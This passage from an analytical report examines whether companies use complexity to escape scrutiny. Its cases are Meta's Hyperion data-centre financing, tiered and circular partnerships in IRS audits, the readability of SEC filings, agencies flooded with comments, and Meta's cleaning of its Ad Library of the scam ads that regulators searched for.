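There is also a tension between the short leases and the guarantee. If Meta were reasonably certain to renew, it would have to record more than four years of rent when the leases begin. If it were likely to leave, it would be more likely to have to pay under the guarantee. Meta's treatment is consistent if the campus would keep its value without Meta, but judging that requires a forecast of demand for giant data centres in 2033 and later, which an outsider can hardly check.

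Meta's auditor, EY, seems to have found the question difficult. gmt8press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) reports that EY listed the arrangement as a "key audit matter" in Meta's annual report. Auditors use this label for matters that required especially hard judgments. It doesn't mean that EY disagreed with the result, so the article goes too far in calling it a warning.

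Meta appears to be planning a similar arrangement elsewhere. In March 2026 it approved a plan to transfer data centre assets worth $1.48 billion to a third party in order to develop data centres jointly.

### How much "shadow borrowing" is there?

Hyperion follows a common pattern. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes how a large technology company takes a minority stake in a vehicle, signs long leases or promises to buy computing capacity, and may add guarantees. The vehicle borrows from private credit funds and other institutions, and uses the company's payments to service the debt. The BIS researchers call this "shadow borrowing" because the obligations are economically similar to debt but mostly stay off the companies' balance sheets. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, October 2026) reported that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements were financing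 a rising share of spending on AI infrastructure.

In November 2026, the US Federal Reserve published its first detailed count of commitments by Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. *Fed's first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the companies had signed more than $1 trillion in leases that had not yet started. They also had more than $2 trillion in residual value guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts, which oblige a buyer to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. The seven companies' recorded debt was expected to pass $800 billion by the end of the year.

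The Federal Reserve warns that these figures are "not directly comparable" with debt, so they don't show that the companies owe almost five times what they admit to. The figures are undiscounted, so a payment due in 20 years counts in full, although at 5 percent interest $1 billion due then is worth only about $377 million today. Guarantees count at their maximum even if the companies will probably never have to pay them. The figures also include orders for chips and computing time that the companies have yet to receive, whereas a borrower has already received the money it must repay.

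Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the $3 trillion total from the seven companies' filings. Most of it was the companies' own leases and orders, and only about 4 percent was guarantees for other companies. Nvidia's largest guarantee, worth up to $105 billion, covers a campus in Ohio and pays out only in certain cases, such as a tenant's insolvency. So the total is mostly spending the companies have committed to, and only a small part of it resembles Enron's guaranteed vehicles.

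The Bank of England estimates potential hyperscaler exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The estimate includes debt the companies have already issued, so it roughly matches the Federal Reserve's figures.

### Overseers, credit ratings or shared risk?

The companies' best defence is that these deals are legal and that their filings disclose them. Meta's report gives the ownership split, the rent, the guarantee's threshold, the maximum exposure and why Meta does not consolidate the venture. Lehman disclosed nothing comparable about Repo 105, and Enron's footnotes left out essential facts. An analyst with the seven companies' filings could break down the Federal Reserve's total within two weeks, which would be impossible if the companies were hiding the commitments themselves.

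Disclosure still has gaps. Meta's report mentions "certain other conditions" for a payment under the guarantee without listing them, and does not show how fast the threshold declines. Readers also have to know where to look. Rijo (2026), in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*, notes that Meta's report for the third quarter of 2026 listed $454.52 billion in non-cancelable commitments, while its earnings announcement left out data centre contracts that appear in the full report. After Enron, the SEC required a separate section on off-balance-sheet arrangements, which would have helped, but it dropped that requirement in 2020 and let companies discuss these arrangements elsewhere in their reports.

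There is little reason to think that Meta designed Hyperion to escape regulatory scrutiny. Banks gained from conduits because regulators limit how much banks can borrow against their capital. No regulator sets such a limit for Meta, so it has much less to gain from keeping regulators uninformed, and it would probably want the same deal even if they fully understood it.

Meta's more plausible aim is to protect its credit rating. The Federal Reserve observed that such arrangements let companies with strong credit support weaker projects "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets". But a structure this well known does not easily fool rating agencies. *Off the Books* (Shaping Tomorrow, 2026) reports that Moody's counted $969 billion in future data centre leases at the five largest US operators at the end of 2025, including $662 billion for leases that had not started. A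 company might still benefit if agencies treat a lease more leniently than a bond of the same size, or if investors rely on simple debt ratios that leave leases out. Without internal documents like those from Lehman, we cannot tell how much this mattered to Meta.

Meta says the deal provides speed and flexibility. The deal also shares some risk with other investors. Meta avoids paying most of the construction cost up front and can leave after four years, while the other investors bear losses that the guarantee doesn't cover, including any fall in value after the first 16 years. But Meta keeps much of the risk that matters most to lenders, which is that AI demand will fall short of expectations and leave the campus worth far less than it cost. On the public evidence, Hyperion is mainly a way to raise a large amount of money while keeping the option to leave, though Meta probably also considered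 the favourable accounting.

A structure can hinder supervisors even if nobody designed it to. The Federal Reserve found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt vehicles hold the riskier parts of data centre developers' debt. The largest US bank groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, developers, vehicles, private lenders and utilities. Because many of the loans are private, the Federal Reserve could not measure the full amount of debt. Michael Barr, one of its governors, warned that such opacity can make a sell-off worse, "as it is hard to know where risk resides". Meta's filings show what Meta might owe, but a supervisor has to find out from the insurers which of them would lose money if the Hyperion bonds failed.

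## Do tangled ownership structures protect firms from tax audits?

Tax authorities have to find out who ultimately receives a business's income. In the United States, partnerships make this especially hard. A partnership is a flow-through entity, so it divides its income among its partners and sends each one a Schedule K-1 form stating the share to report. If a partner is itself a partnership, it divides its share again. In a tiered partnership, income passes through several of these layers before it reaches a taxpayer.

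### Following one dollar

Suppose partnership A earns one dollar. Alice owns 60 percent of A, and partnership B owns 40 percent. Bob and partnership C each own half of B. Carol owns 75 percent of C, and a tax-exempt pension fund owns the rest. The third column of the table shows where the dollar ends up.

| Final recipient | Route | Tiered structure | Same structure with a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
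| Alice | A | 60 cents | 63 cents |
| Bob | A, B | 20 cents | 21 cents |
| Carol | A, B, C | 15 cents | 16 cents |
| Pension fund | A, B, C | 5 cents | – |

An examiner who starts with Carol's return sees only 15 cents from C. If A exaggerated its expenses, Carol's reported income is too low even though she copied the figure from C's form correctly. To find the error, the examiner has to work back through C and B to A.

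In a circular partnership, the chain of ownership leads back to its starting point. Suppose A, instead of the pension fund, owns a quarter of C. Five cents of the dollar then return to A, which divides them again, and a quarter of a cent comes back the second time. The last column shows the final result. The calculation is easy here because the shares are fixed and B and C earn nothing of their own, but real partnerships can split different kinds of income in different proportions. Income can even loop into a different tax year, according to *Tax Enforcement* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

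Cooper, McClelland and colleagues (2016), in *Business in the United States*, tried to trace nearly all US partnership income for 2011. Their program first solved the partnerships that had no other partnerships among their owners, which left 503,943 unsolved. It then solved those whose partners it had already solved, and repeated this step until it stopped making progress after 22 rounds. The remaining 22,417 partnerships were in ownership loops or depended on partnerships that were. They made up less than 1 percent of all partnerships but issued nearly 40 percent of the K-1s.

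About 15 percent of partnership income came from these circular structures, and 20 percent went to partners whose type the researchers could not identify. Allowing for overlap, the two problems affected 30 percent of partnership income, or about $200 billion.

This income was not necessarily untaxed or hidden from the IRS. For the circular structures, Cooper and colleagues could see the income leaving the group but could not match it to the partnership that earned it. They suspected that most of the unidentified partners' income went to corporations. Unlike researchers working with anonymised records, an IRS examiner could also ask a partnership about its partners.

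Circular partnerships' income was taxed at an estimated 8.8 percent, compared with 17.1 percent for other partnerships, although the researchers had to assume a rate for the unidentified partners. Taxing circular partnerships at 17.1 percent too would have raised the average for all partnerships only from 15.9 to 17.1 percent, still below the 31.6 percent that traditional corporations and their shareholders paid. Partnerships paid less mainly because 45 percent of their income was capital gains and dividends, which are taxed at lower rates, and because foreign and tax-exempt partners received about 15 percent of it.

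### The Spiderweb study

In *The Spiderweb of Partnership Tax Structures*, Hess, Black and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the IRS audits complicated partnerships. They used confidential tax records from 2013 to 2015 covering 7.4 million firm-years, where a firm-year is one partnership in one year.

About 80 percent of the groups were "simple", meaning a single partnership with only individuals as partners. All others counted as "complex", which is a broad definition. About 63 percent of the complex groups contained only one partnership and qualified because, for example, one of its partners was a company or a trust.

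To measure degrees of complexity, Hess and colleagues combined ten features of each ownership network into one score:

- the numbers of partnerships, individuals, trusts and estates, two kinds of corporation, and owners of unknown type
- the length of the longest ownership chain
- the most K-1s that any one entity received, and the most that any one entity issued
- whether the network contained a loop

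They chose the weights by principal components analysis, which finds the single combination of features that captures the most variation in them. Chain length and the number of partnerships received the largest weights, and loops the smallest. The score captures only 28 percent of the variation, so two networks with the same score can look quite different.

The IRS assessed extra tax in about half of the 16,699 audits in the sample. When the complexity score was one standard deviation higher, an assessment was 2 percentage points less likely, a drop of about 4 percent. For the most complex partnerships, it was 7.7 points less likely, a drop of about 15 percent. But when auditors did assess extra tax, the amount was larger by about $56,700 for each standard deviation, although the statistical evidence for this figure is fairly weak. If audits that found nothing are included, the average assessment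 still rose by about $13,000.

For each dollar spent on auditing complex partnerships, including agents' time and overheads, the IRS proposed about $20 in tax. The figure was about $10 for simple partnerships, and an earlier study had found $2.50 for corporate audits. The IRS may never collect some of the proposed tax. The $20 is also an average, so extra audits could bring in less if the IRS already picks the most promising cases.

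The lower chance of an assessment could mean that complexity stopped auditors from finding unpaid tax, or that complex partnerships more often paid what they owed. Hess and colleagues measured noncompliance by assessments, so they could not observe tax that auditors missed.

Skilled tax planning is one possible explanation. If it were responsible, the pattern should be strongest among partnerships with wealthy owners or experienced tax preparers. Instead, it was clear only among partnerships without a partner earning over $1 million a year. The wealthy group may still have had an advantage, since 42 percent of its audits led to an assessment, compared with 53 percent for the others. The test of tax preparers was weak because only 263 audited partnerships used a firm that handled enough returns to count as sophisticated.

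Audit length offers a better explanation. Audits of simple partnerships clustered around one typical length, while audits of complex partnerships clustered around two, about four hours and 33 hours, and more of them lasted over 200 hours. Many of the very short audits ended with no change to the return, while the longest were more likely to produce a large assessment.

Hess and colleagues suggest that closing some cases early may be efficient because it frees examiners for better ones. That is reasonable if examiners can quickly see that a return is sound. But four hours is very little time to trace income through several tiers, and examiners might also close cases that look too difficult. The recorded hours are consistent with both explanations. If examiners are giving up, complexity protects firms much as it does in the inspection model with a fixed time for each examination.

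### Does complexity prevent audits from starting?

The Spiderweb study provides little evidence on whether complexity helps a partnership avoid an audit altogether. The IRS did not allow Hess and colleagues to publish a model of how it selects returns for audit, because taxpayers could use it to avoid selection. They could only compare the range of complexity among audited partnerships with the range among all partnerships, and the two were roughly the same.

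The IRS audited about 0.25 percent of complex partnerships and 0.22 percent of simple ones, so complexity did not obviously protect partnerships from audits. But complex partnerships had nearly three times the assets of simple ones on average, and audited partnerships tended to be large. A complex partnership may therefore have been less likely to be audited than a simple one of the same size.

Hess and colleagues also left out the most tangled structures. They dropped 2.2 million firm-years in networks with more than a million partnerships and owners because they could not untangle those networks with anonymised data.

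GAO studied partnerships with at least $100 million in assets and at least 100 partners. For 2019, the IRS audited 54 of 20,052.

| | 2007 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Large partnerships | 7,865 | 20,052 |
| Audits | 109 | 54 |
| Audit rate | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| IRS examination and collection staff | 42,334 | 29,701 |
| IRS funding, in 2022 dollars | $14.4 billion | $12.7 billion |

IRS officials blamed budget constraints for the lower audit rate, an explanation the figures partly support. If audits had fallen only in proportion to staff numbers, the IRS would have carried out about 76 for 2019. Even 109 audits would have covered only 0.5 percent of the partnerships that existed by then, so the growing number of partnerships explains most of the fall in the rate. The loss of staff explains some of the rest. Complexity may also have contributed, but the IRS had moved staff to other priorities, such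 as wealthy individuals, and could still open more audits for 2019.

### Why so many audits find nothing

Budget cuts do less to explain why the audits that took place found so little. For 2010 to 2018, almost 81 percent of large partnership audits ended with no change to the return. This was more than double the rate for large corporations, which the same agency audited during the same budget cuts. The rate was also lower for partnerships of all sizes, at 44 percent for 2014 and 47 percent for 2021, according to TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax.

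Complexity is a plausible reason for the difference. All four groups of IRS staff that GAO interviewed described partnership structures as a challenge. On average, large partnership audits ended 1,090 days after the return was filed, just inside the three-year limit for assessing tax. Some may have ended because time ran out, but the IRS does not track how many.

For returns before 2018, the law also required the IRS to pass any change in a partnership's income on to the partners' own returns, which could mean thousands of them. The IRS can now usually assess the tax on the partnership. Large partnerships also probably have better advisers than small ones, and some may simply have filed correct returns. The evidence therefore suggests that complexity makes audits less productive, but it does not show by how much. The small number of audits has more to do with staff, priorities and the growth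 of partnerships than with complexity.

When audits of large partnerships did change the tax return, they reduced the partnership's reported income by $264,000 on average. This doesn't necessarily contradict the $20 return in the Spiderweb study, because the two results cover different partnerships. The tables by Hess and colleagues list none with assets of $50 million or more, while the partnerships GAO studied had average assets of $818 million in 2019. The measures also differ, because a change in a partnership's income can affect each partner's tax differently.

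TIGTA nevertheless cites the $20 figure in its report on large partnerships. It also states that average adjustments were eight times higher for complex partnerships than for large corporations, but the eightfold difference that Hess and colleagues found was in assessments per dollar spent on audits, not in the size of the adjustments. Audits of the very largest partnerships may not return $20 for each dollar spent.

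### Using AI to choose whom to audit

Choosing audit targets better could help if auditors are spending time on partnerships that owe nothing. For returns from 2021, the IRS used a machine-learning model to score the risk of 282,884 partnerships with over $10 million in assets. The model identified 1,617 of the largest for consideration. The IRS picked 150 of these for closer review, chose 78 to audit, and later added four partnerships with related transactions, for a total of 82.

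The model has not yet solved the problem of audits that find nothing. By the end of 2025, the IRS had closed 36 of the 82 cases, 33 of them with no change to the return. Another 43 audits were still under way, and three returns had no examiner yet. The final results may be better, because the longest audits in the Spiderweb study were the most likely to lead to large assessments.

GAO had already found weaknesses in the model's design. IRS experts chose and weighted the warning signs, but the agency did not check their choices against past audit results. It tested the model on returns that the model had already flagged, so the tests could not show what the model missed. Because the IRS audits few large partnerships, it also has little data for improving how it selects future audits.

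An older IRS model has a different problem because it looks for unusual partnerships. To support its assumptions, the IRS cited a study suggesting that partnerships copy rivals who get away with underpaying tax. If they do, a partnership that breaks the rules may look normal.

The newer model missed some large partnerships regardless of how complex they were, because the IRS ran it only once for 2021 returns. That excluded 2,204 returns that arrived after February 2023. TIGTA warned that partnerships could use such gaps to avoid a layer of review, and the IRS agreed to run the model several times a year.

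The IRS also has fewer people to follow up on what a model finds. It had planned to raise the audit rate for partnerships with at least $10 million in assets tenfold from its 2019 level, to 1 percent for 2026. Congress provided $45.6 billion for tax enforcement in 2022 but later took back $41.8 billion. The IRS unit that audits partnerships had 1,079 employees in January 2025 and lost more than a fifth of them by the end of the year. Nearly half of those who left were revenue agents, who carry out audits.

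### Anonymous shell companies

A tiered partnership can be hard to follow even if it discloses every owner. An anonymous shell company may simply be a single entity with no real business, but outsiders don't know who owns it.

In an experiment described in *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easily people could obtain anonymous shell companies. Posing as consultants seeking to set up a company, they sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards call for these firms to identify a company's real owner. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

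If the firm that created a company never learned who owned it, authorities who demand the firm's records will not find the owner there. But the experiment measured how easy it was to obtain anonymous companies, not how many people used them to evade tax.

The US Congress tried to close this gap with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. Sidley's *U.S. FinCEN Issues Final Rule Ending Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirement* explains that the law was meant to stop people from using anonymous companies for tax fraud, money laundering and other crimes. The act required companies to report their "beneficial owners", the people who ultimately own or control them, to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit.

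The U.S. Department of the Treasury has since removed most of that requirement. It announced in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that US companies and US persons would no longer have to report, and that FinCEN would delete the information it already held about US persons. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States generally still have to report their foreign owners. The rule took effect on August 14, 2026, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* by Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz.

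Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would spare millions of law-abiding business owners a burden without compromising national security. The attorneys general of 20 states and Washington, D.C. sued on October 27, 2026 to overturn the rule and stop the deletion, as Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports. They argue that FinCEN exempted nearly all the companies Congress meant to cover, and that the deletion could deprive investigators of useful information.

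A complete ownership register would help an examiner find out who owns an anonymous company, but it would not make a web of partnerships easier to audit. The IRS already receives K-1s identifying the partners in such a web, and it still has to work out whether each partnership reported and divided its income correctly.

### Do owners build these webs to avoid audits?

None of the partnership studies used internal documents that could reveal why owners chose their structures. IRS officials told GAO that they generally do not examine why a business has taken a particular form, although they can act if they believe the form serves an abusive tax purpose.

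Many ownership webs have an ordinary explanation. About 84 percent of large partnerships work in finance, insurance, real estate or leasing, where investment funds often put money into other funds and each building may have its own company. In the Spiderweb study, finance partnerships were 14 percentage points more likely to be complex than otherwise similar ones. Size, industry and the other features in the study explained only about 8 percent of the variation in whether a partnership was complex. The rest could reflect attempts to hide income, but also family arrangements, old business deals and many other things that do not appear on a tax return.

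In 2002, 36 large partnerships had 20 or more tiers of ownership. By 2019, well before AI could design ownership schemes, more than 6,000 did, or 31 percent of all large partnerships. The audit rate fell over much of this period, which weakens the case that owners added tiers in response to a greater risk of detection. In the inspection model, extra tiers are most useful when audits would otherwise be a real threat.

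Owners may still have taken advantage of weak enforcement. An internal IRS review in 2022 concluded that tax advisers may believe partnerships face less enforcement, and that this belief may have encouraged taxpayers to use partnerships for noncompliance. But an owner who expects no audit can choose a partnership for that reason without making it complex.

Cooper and colleagues worry that the tax code encourages firms to organise opaquely to pay less tax. The low tax rate on circular partnerships fits this concern, but does not show whether the tax saving depended on the structure being hard to follow.

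The 2018 change in audit procedures made tiered partnerships easier for the IRS to audit, so it could provide a better test. If owners had been adding tiers to exhaust auditors, they should have added them more slowly after the change, especially in partnerships that faced a serious chance of an audit. The Spiderweb data end in 2015, but the IRS has the later K-1s needed for this test.

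## Do firms write filings to keep regulators and investors from understanding them?

In the United States, a company that sells shares to the public has to explain itself to investors in an annual report called a 10-K, which the SEC publishes. Managers who wanted to hide a bad year without lying could describe it in difficult prose. Researchers have looked for signs of this in tens of thousands of filings, using software to score how hard each one is to read.

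### Scoring a sentence

The most common measure is the Fog index:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

The score estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs to understand a text on first reading. A text that scores 12 to 14 counts as ideal, and one that scores 18 or more counts as unreadable.

Suppose a company writes, "We lost money because our largest customer cancelled its contract and we could not find another buyer for the equipment." Three of the 20 words ("customer", "another" and "equipment"), or 15 percent, have three syllables, so the score is 0.4 × (20 + 15), or 14. The company could also write, "Profitability deteriorated following the termination of a significant customer relationship and the unavailability of alternative purchasers for the associated equipment." This sentence also has 20 words, but 12 of them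 have three or more syllables, so it scores 32.

The readability index doesn't measure meaning. "We wrote a put on our own stock" scores 3.2, which suggests that a young child could understand it, but it means the company has promised to buy its own shares at a fixed price, even if their market value collapses. Moving the worst news to page 90 doesn't change the score, and leaving it out may improve the score. Omitting Repo 105 would not have worsened the score of Lehman's accounts.

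### Bad years and long sentences

Li (2006), in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, used the Fog index, a measure of reading difficulty, to score 55,719 annual reports filed between 1994 and 2004. The average score was 19.4, compared with 15.2 for a month of Wall Street Journal editorials. Companies with lower earnings filed longer reports with higher Fog scores. The published version, Li (2008), kept both findings, and other researchers often cite it as evidence that managers hide bad news in difficult prose.

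The difference in Fog is tiny, however. Li found that a company a quarter of the way up the earnings ranking scored about 0.05 higher than one three quarters of the way up, which is equivalent to adding one word to every eight sentences. The difference in length is larger. Li calls it small too, but the figures imply that loss-making companies wrote reports about 20 percent longer than similar profitable ones. That is several thousand extra words, although a loss also gives a company more to explain.

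Li's stronger result is that profitable companies with harder-to-read reports tended to see their profits fade sooner. Each dollar of profit predicted about five cents less profit the following year at a company at the 75th percentile of Fog than at one at the 25th. The link was stronger at companies with more unexercised stock options, whose holders gain from a high share price. This is some evidence of intent, because it ties difficult prose to a motive for hiding the truth.

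Other results don't fit that explanation well. If managers were hiding lasting problems, the companies with the most persistent losses should have had the hardest reports to read, but Li found no such pattern. Psychologists have found that liars use fewer words like "I" and "except", but companies with low earnings used more of them. Hard-to-read reports also did not predict lower share returns over the next four years, so investors seem to have understood what the reports implied. Li admits that the benefit to managers of writing such reports "remains a puzzle" and that bad news may simply be harder to present.

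Reports have meanwhile become harder to read in general. *Lost in the fog* (2025) examined the section where managers discuss their results, using nearly 200,000 filings over 26 years. The schooling needed to understand it rose by almost a month each year, or about two years in total. The gap Li found in the same section between weaker and stronger earners was about 0.18 Fog points, roughly what this trend adds in just over two years. More demanding disclosure rules and more complicated businesses are likelier causes of such a broad rise, which bad news at particular companies can't explain.

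### Separating confusion from detail

An explanation may be difficult because it contains more information or because managers want to obscure something. Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, tried to separate these causes using earnings calls, in which managers present quarterly results and then take questions from share analysts. Analysts have little reason to obscure anything, so their language shows roughly how much complexity the subject requires.

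Suppose a manager's answers score 16 on the Fog index, while the analysts' questions and the nature of the business predict a score of 13. The method treats the 13 points as information and the other 3 as obfuscation. Arnold (2018), in a digest also titled *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, reports the results for 60,172 calls from 2002 to 2011. The information gap between managers and investors tended to be larger when calls contained more obfuscation and smaller when they contained more information. A median level of obfuscation was associated with a fall of up to 12 percent in liquidity, the ease of trading a share without moving its price. Calls by companies doing badly generally contained both kinds of complexity.

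"Obfuscation" here is whatever the prediction doesn't explain, so it could include a chief executive's rambling or a script that lawyers made too cautious. *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity* reduces this problem by allowing for each company's usual style. In almost 30,000 calls from 2006 to 2016, obfuscation preceded weaker earnings growth and information preceded stronger growth. The measure therefore seems to capture something managers know and would rather not discuss. But analysts noticed and lowered their forecasts after such calls, and share prices fell.

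Experiments suggest a more innocent explanation of how managers write. In *Firm performance, reporting goals, and language choices in narrative disclosures* (Asay, Libby and Rennekamp, 2018), experienced managers wrote bad news less readably than good news only when they had a stronger motive to make themselves look good. Even then, the gap arose mainly because they worked harder to make good news clear, not because they deliberately obscured bad news. This is still biased reporting, but it is deliberate complexity only if managers leave bad news unpolished because readers will struggle with it.

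Unclear writing can also lower what people think a company is worth. The American Accounting Association's *More than helpful to investors, presenting financial results readably pays off* (2017) describes an experiment in which 203 people recruited online valued an invented sporting-goods company. Everyone saw the same mixed results in either a clear or a hard-to-read press release, along with outside opinions that were all positive or all negative. People who got the unclear release and negative opinions rated the company 6.10 on an 11-point scale, while the other three groups gave it between 6.80 and 6.91. Negative opinions did little harm when the release was clear, but readers relied on them when it was not. Scott Asay, one of the researchers, thinks that poor readability "probably has less to do with deliberate obfuscation" than with how hard it is to write clearly, especially about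 poor results.

Companies can also write complicated filings after good news. In *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, Aghamolla and Smith (2022) sorted quarterly results from 1994 to 2019 into ten groups by how the company's share price moved when it announced its earnings. Reports were most complex after very good and very bad news, and simpler in between. The differences were again small, with average Fog scores in all ten groups between about 19.5 and 19.7. This doesn't strictly contradict Li, who looked at earnings rather than surprises, because a company can lose money and still do better than investors feared.

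Aghamolla and Smith explain the pattern with a model in which only expert investors can tell useful detail from padding. Other investors can see only that a report is complicated. A manager with excellent news includes technical detail because experts will understand it and bid up the share price. A manager with terrible news adds irrelevant detail, and most investors can't tell the two reports apart. A manager with moderately bad news writes simply so that investors won't think the news is worse. If the model is right, regulators who investigated every company with a high Fog score would investigate some of the best performers along with the worst.

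### Does obscurity work on the SEC?

The SEC must review each public company's filings at least once every three years. If its staff see a possible problem, they send a comment letter. The company replies, and the exchange continues until the staff have no more comments.

*The Readability of Company Responses to SEC Comment Letters*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, summarises a study by the accounting researchers Cory Cassell, Lauren Cunningham and Ling Lei Lisic. When a company's reply was less readable, the SEC took longer to send its next letter, and the company was more likely to amend its filing or restate its accounts. The result was the same for three readability measures, after controlling for the number of comments in the SEC's first letter and for how readable that letter and the 10-K were.

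On average, companies that replied obscurely were not treated more leniently. The obscurity may not have caused their worse outcomes, since a company with a real error has more trouble explaining it and more reason to correct it. The researchers acknowledge that they could not rule out such hidden differences between companies. Their study also covers only companies that the SEC had already questioned, so it misses any that avoided questions because their filings were too dense for the staff to spot the problem.

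A change in file format provides evidence on that earlier stage. In June 2019 the SEC began requiring the largest companies to use Inline XBRL, which puts computer-readable labels inside a financial report so that software can find particular figures and topics. Other companies had to follow in 2020 and 2021. *Do Machine-Readable Disclosures Facilitate Regulatory Scrutiny*, a master's thesis (Xu, 2024), compared the largest companies with the others over the year before and the year after the June 2019 deadline.

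The largest companies' chance of getting a comment letter rose by 52 percent relative to the others, so a 10 percent chance, for example, would have become about 15 percent. The letters also covered more topics and arrived sooner. The effect was greater in the SEC's busy season and in offices with more companies to review, which suggests that the staff had been missing problems for lack of time. Xu found no significant change in accounting quality that could explain the extra letters. The second year overlapped with the Covid pandemic, which may have affected large and small companies differently, but an alternative test based on the adoption cut-off gave similar results.

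Xu's findings are compatible with those on company replies. Until the SEC notices a problem, anything that slows its staff makes them less likely to find it. Once they have asked about it, a confusing answer may only lead to another letter. A company might therefore gain from a difficult annual report but not from a difficult reply. However, Xu studied labels rather than prose, so the thesis doesn't show that harder sentences reduce scrutiny. Companies also hadn't chosen the old format to hide anything.

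### Flooding an agency with information

Companies also send regulators a lot of information that nobody demanded. When a US agency drafts a rule, anyone can comment on it, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency ignores a significant comment. Wagner (2010) argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that this system rewards people for sending too much information. Neither Congress nor the courts make them filter it. In a shorter article with the same title, Wagner (2011) explains that the details can pile up until only the best-informed insiders can follow how the agency reached its decision.

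Wagner calls this "information capture", and it can happen unintentionally. A company may overwhelm the agency by sending every objection it can think of in case it later wants to sue. Its motive is then to protect itself in court, much like that of the lawyers who fill annual reports with warnings.

Wagner and two co-authors later counted how often industry and public interest groups contacted the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about 90 rules on toxic air pollution. Before the EPA published a proposal, industry contacted it informally an average of 84 times per rule, compared with 0.7 times for public interest groups. Once the EPA invited formal comments, industry submitted about 81 percent of them and public interest groups 4 percent.

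These figures show a huge imbalance, but not necessarily that companies flooded the agency with information. The stage before a proposal lasted a little under four years on average, according to a review of the study on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, so 84 communications come to fewer than two a month. Some may have been enormous, but the count doesn't measure their size. *Sen. Warren’s Baseless Criticism of Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that favours less regulation, makes another reasonable objection, that the EPA needs information from the companies because it has to base these standards on the best performers in each industry. To show that companies were trying to exhaust the agency, one would need to know what they sent and whether the EPA could use it.

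### Meta's advertising library

The clearest evidence that a company tried to manage what regulators saw concerns a public database, not complicated documents. Meta's Ad Library lets anyone search the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In December 2025, Reuters drew on Meta's internal documents to report how the company had used the database (reprinted in Carrier Management, 2025).

In 2024 scam ads were spreading on Meta's platforms, and the company feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. It knew that regulators there were searching the Ad Library to check its progress. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people used to find scam ads there, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the suspicious ads that came up. One document described the aim as making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".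 Eventually the staff went four days without finding any.

Meta then used the method in other markets, including the United States, Europe and India. Staff built keyword lists for each country "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". Managers also considered removing keyword search but feared how regulators would react. Meta had a strong financial reason to avoid compulsory verification, because it estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8 percent.

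Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the deletions were not misleading, because they removed the ads from Meta's platforms as well as from the library. He said that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms, and that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year. *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, the Pulitzer Prizes' page on the coverage's 2026 award, also quotes Stone's complaint that documents behind an earlier report gave "a selective view". But Stone confirmed that Meta's teams regularly search the library for scam ads, so the dispute is mainly about why they did it and whether it misled anyone.

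Both sides can be right about the deletions. Suppose a Meta platform has 1,000 scam ads, and 100 of them appear under the keywords regulators use. If Meta deletes those 100, users are slightly safer, since the total falls by 10 percent. But the regulators see a fall of 100 percent. They can no longer learn much about the rest of the platform from their searches, even though every result is accurate.

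The documents are much better evidence of intent than any Fog score, because they name regulators as the audience. They don't prove that the clean-up is why Japan did not impose the verification rule. A leading legislator praised the fall in scam ads, but Meta had also reduced their number, and the government may have had other reasons for its decision.

On December 3, 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta's handling of scam ads had broken the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The Commission said it had found millions of deceptive ads, and that Meta had not properly assessed the risk or done enough to detect the fake accounts behind them. Meta firmly rejected the findings, which could lead to a fine of up to 6 percent of its yearly revenue. The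 reported findings don't concern the Ad Library searches, but they suggest that cleaner search results did not satisfy a regulator that could investigate further.

### Filings written by AI, or for it

AI can make a filing easier to read without making it more informative. Esade's *When AI writes risk*, written by one of the researchers, describes a study of more than 5 million sentences from US companies' risk disclosures between 2019 and 2024. The number of sentences the researchers classed as AI-generated rose 38 percent after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Sections with more of these sentences were shorter and clearer, but also more repetitive and less specific to the company. When companies filed such sections, investors traded less and share prices reacted more weakly.

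The 38 percent figure needs some caution because a percentage rise means the researchers' method was already flagging sentences before ChatGPT, when few companies can have been using AI to write filings. Some of the flagged sentences were therefore probably stock phrases written by people. Stock phrases give investors little information whoever writes them, which could explain part of the weaker market reaction. The study also gives no sign that companies used AI to conceal risks, and a wish to save time would be enough to explain why they used it. Even so, these filings would get better Fog scores, so the score may become a worse guide to opacity as more companies write with AI.

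Investors also use AI to read filings, and Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies draft their filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down bad news. It doesn't name the companies or quote a document that shows this intention.

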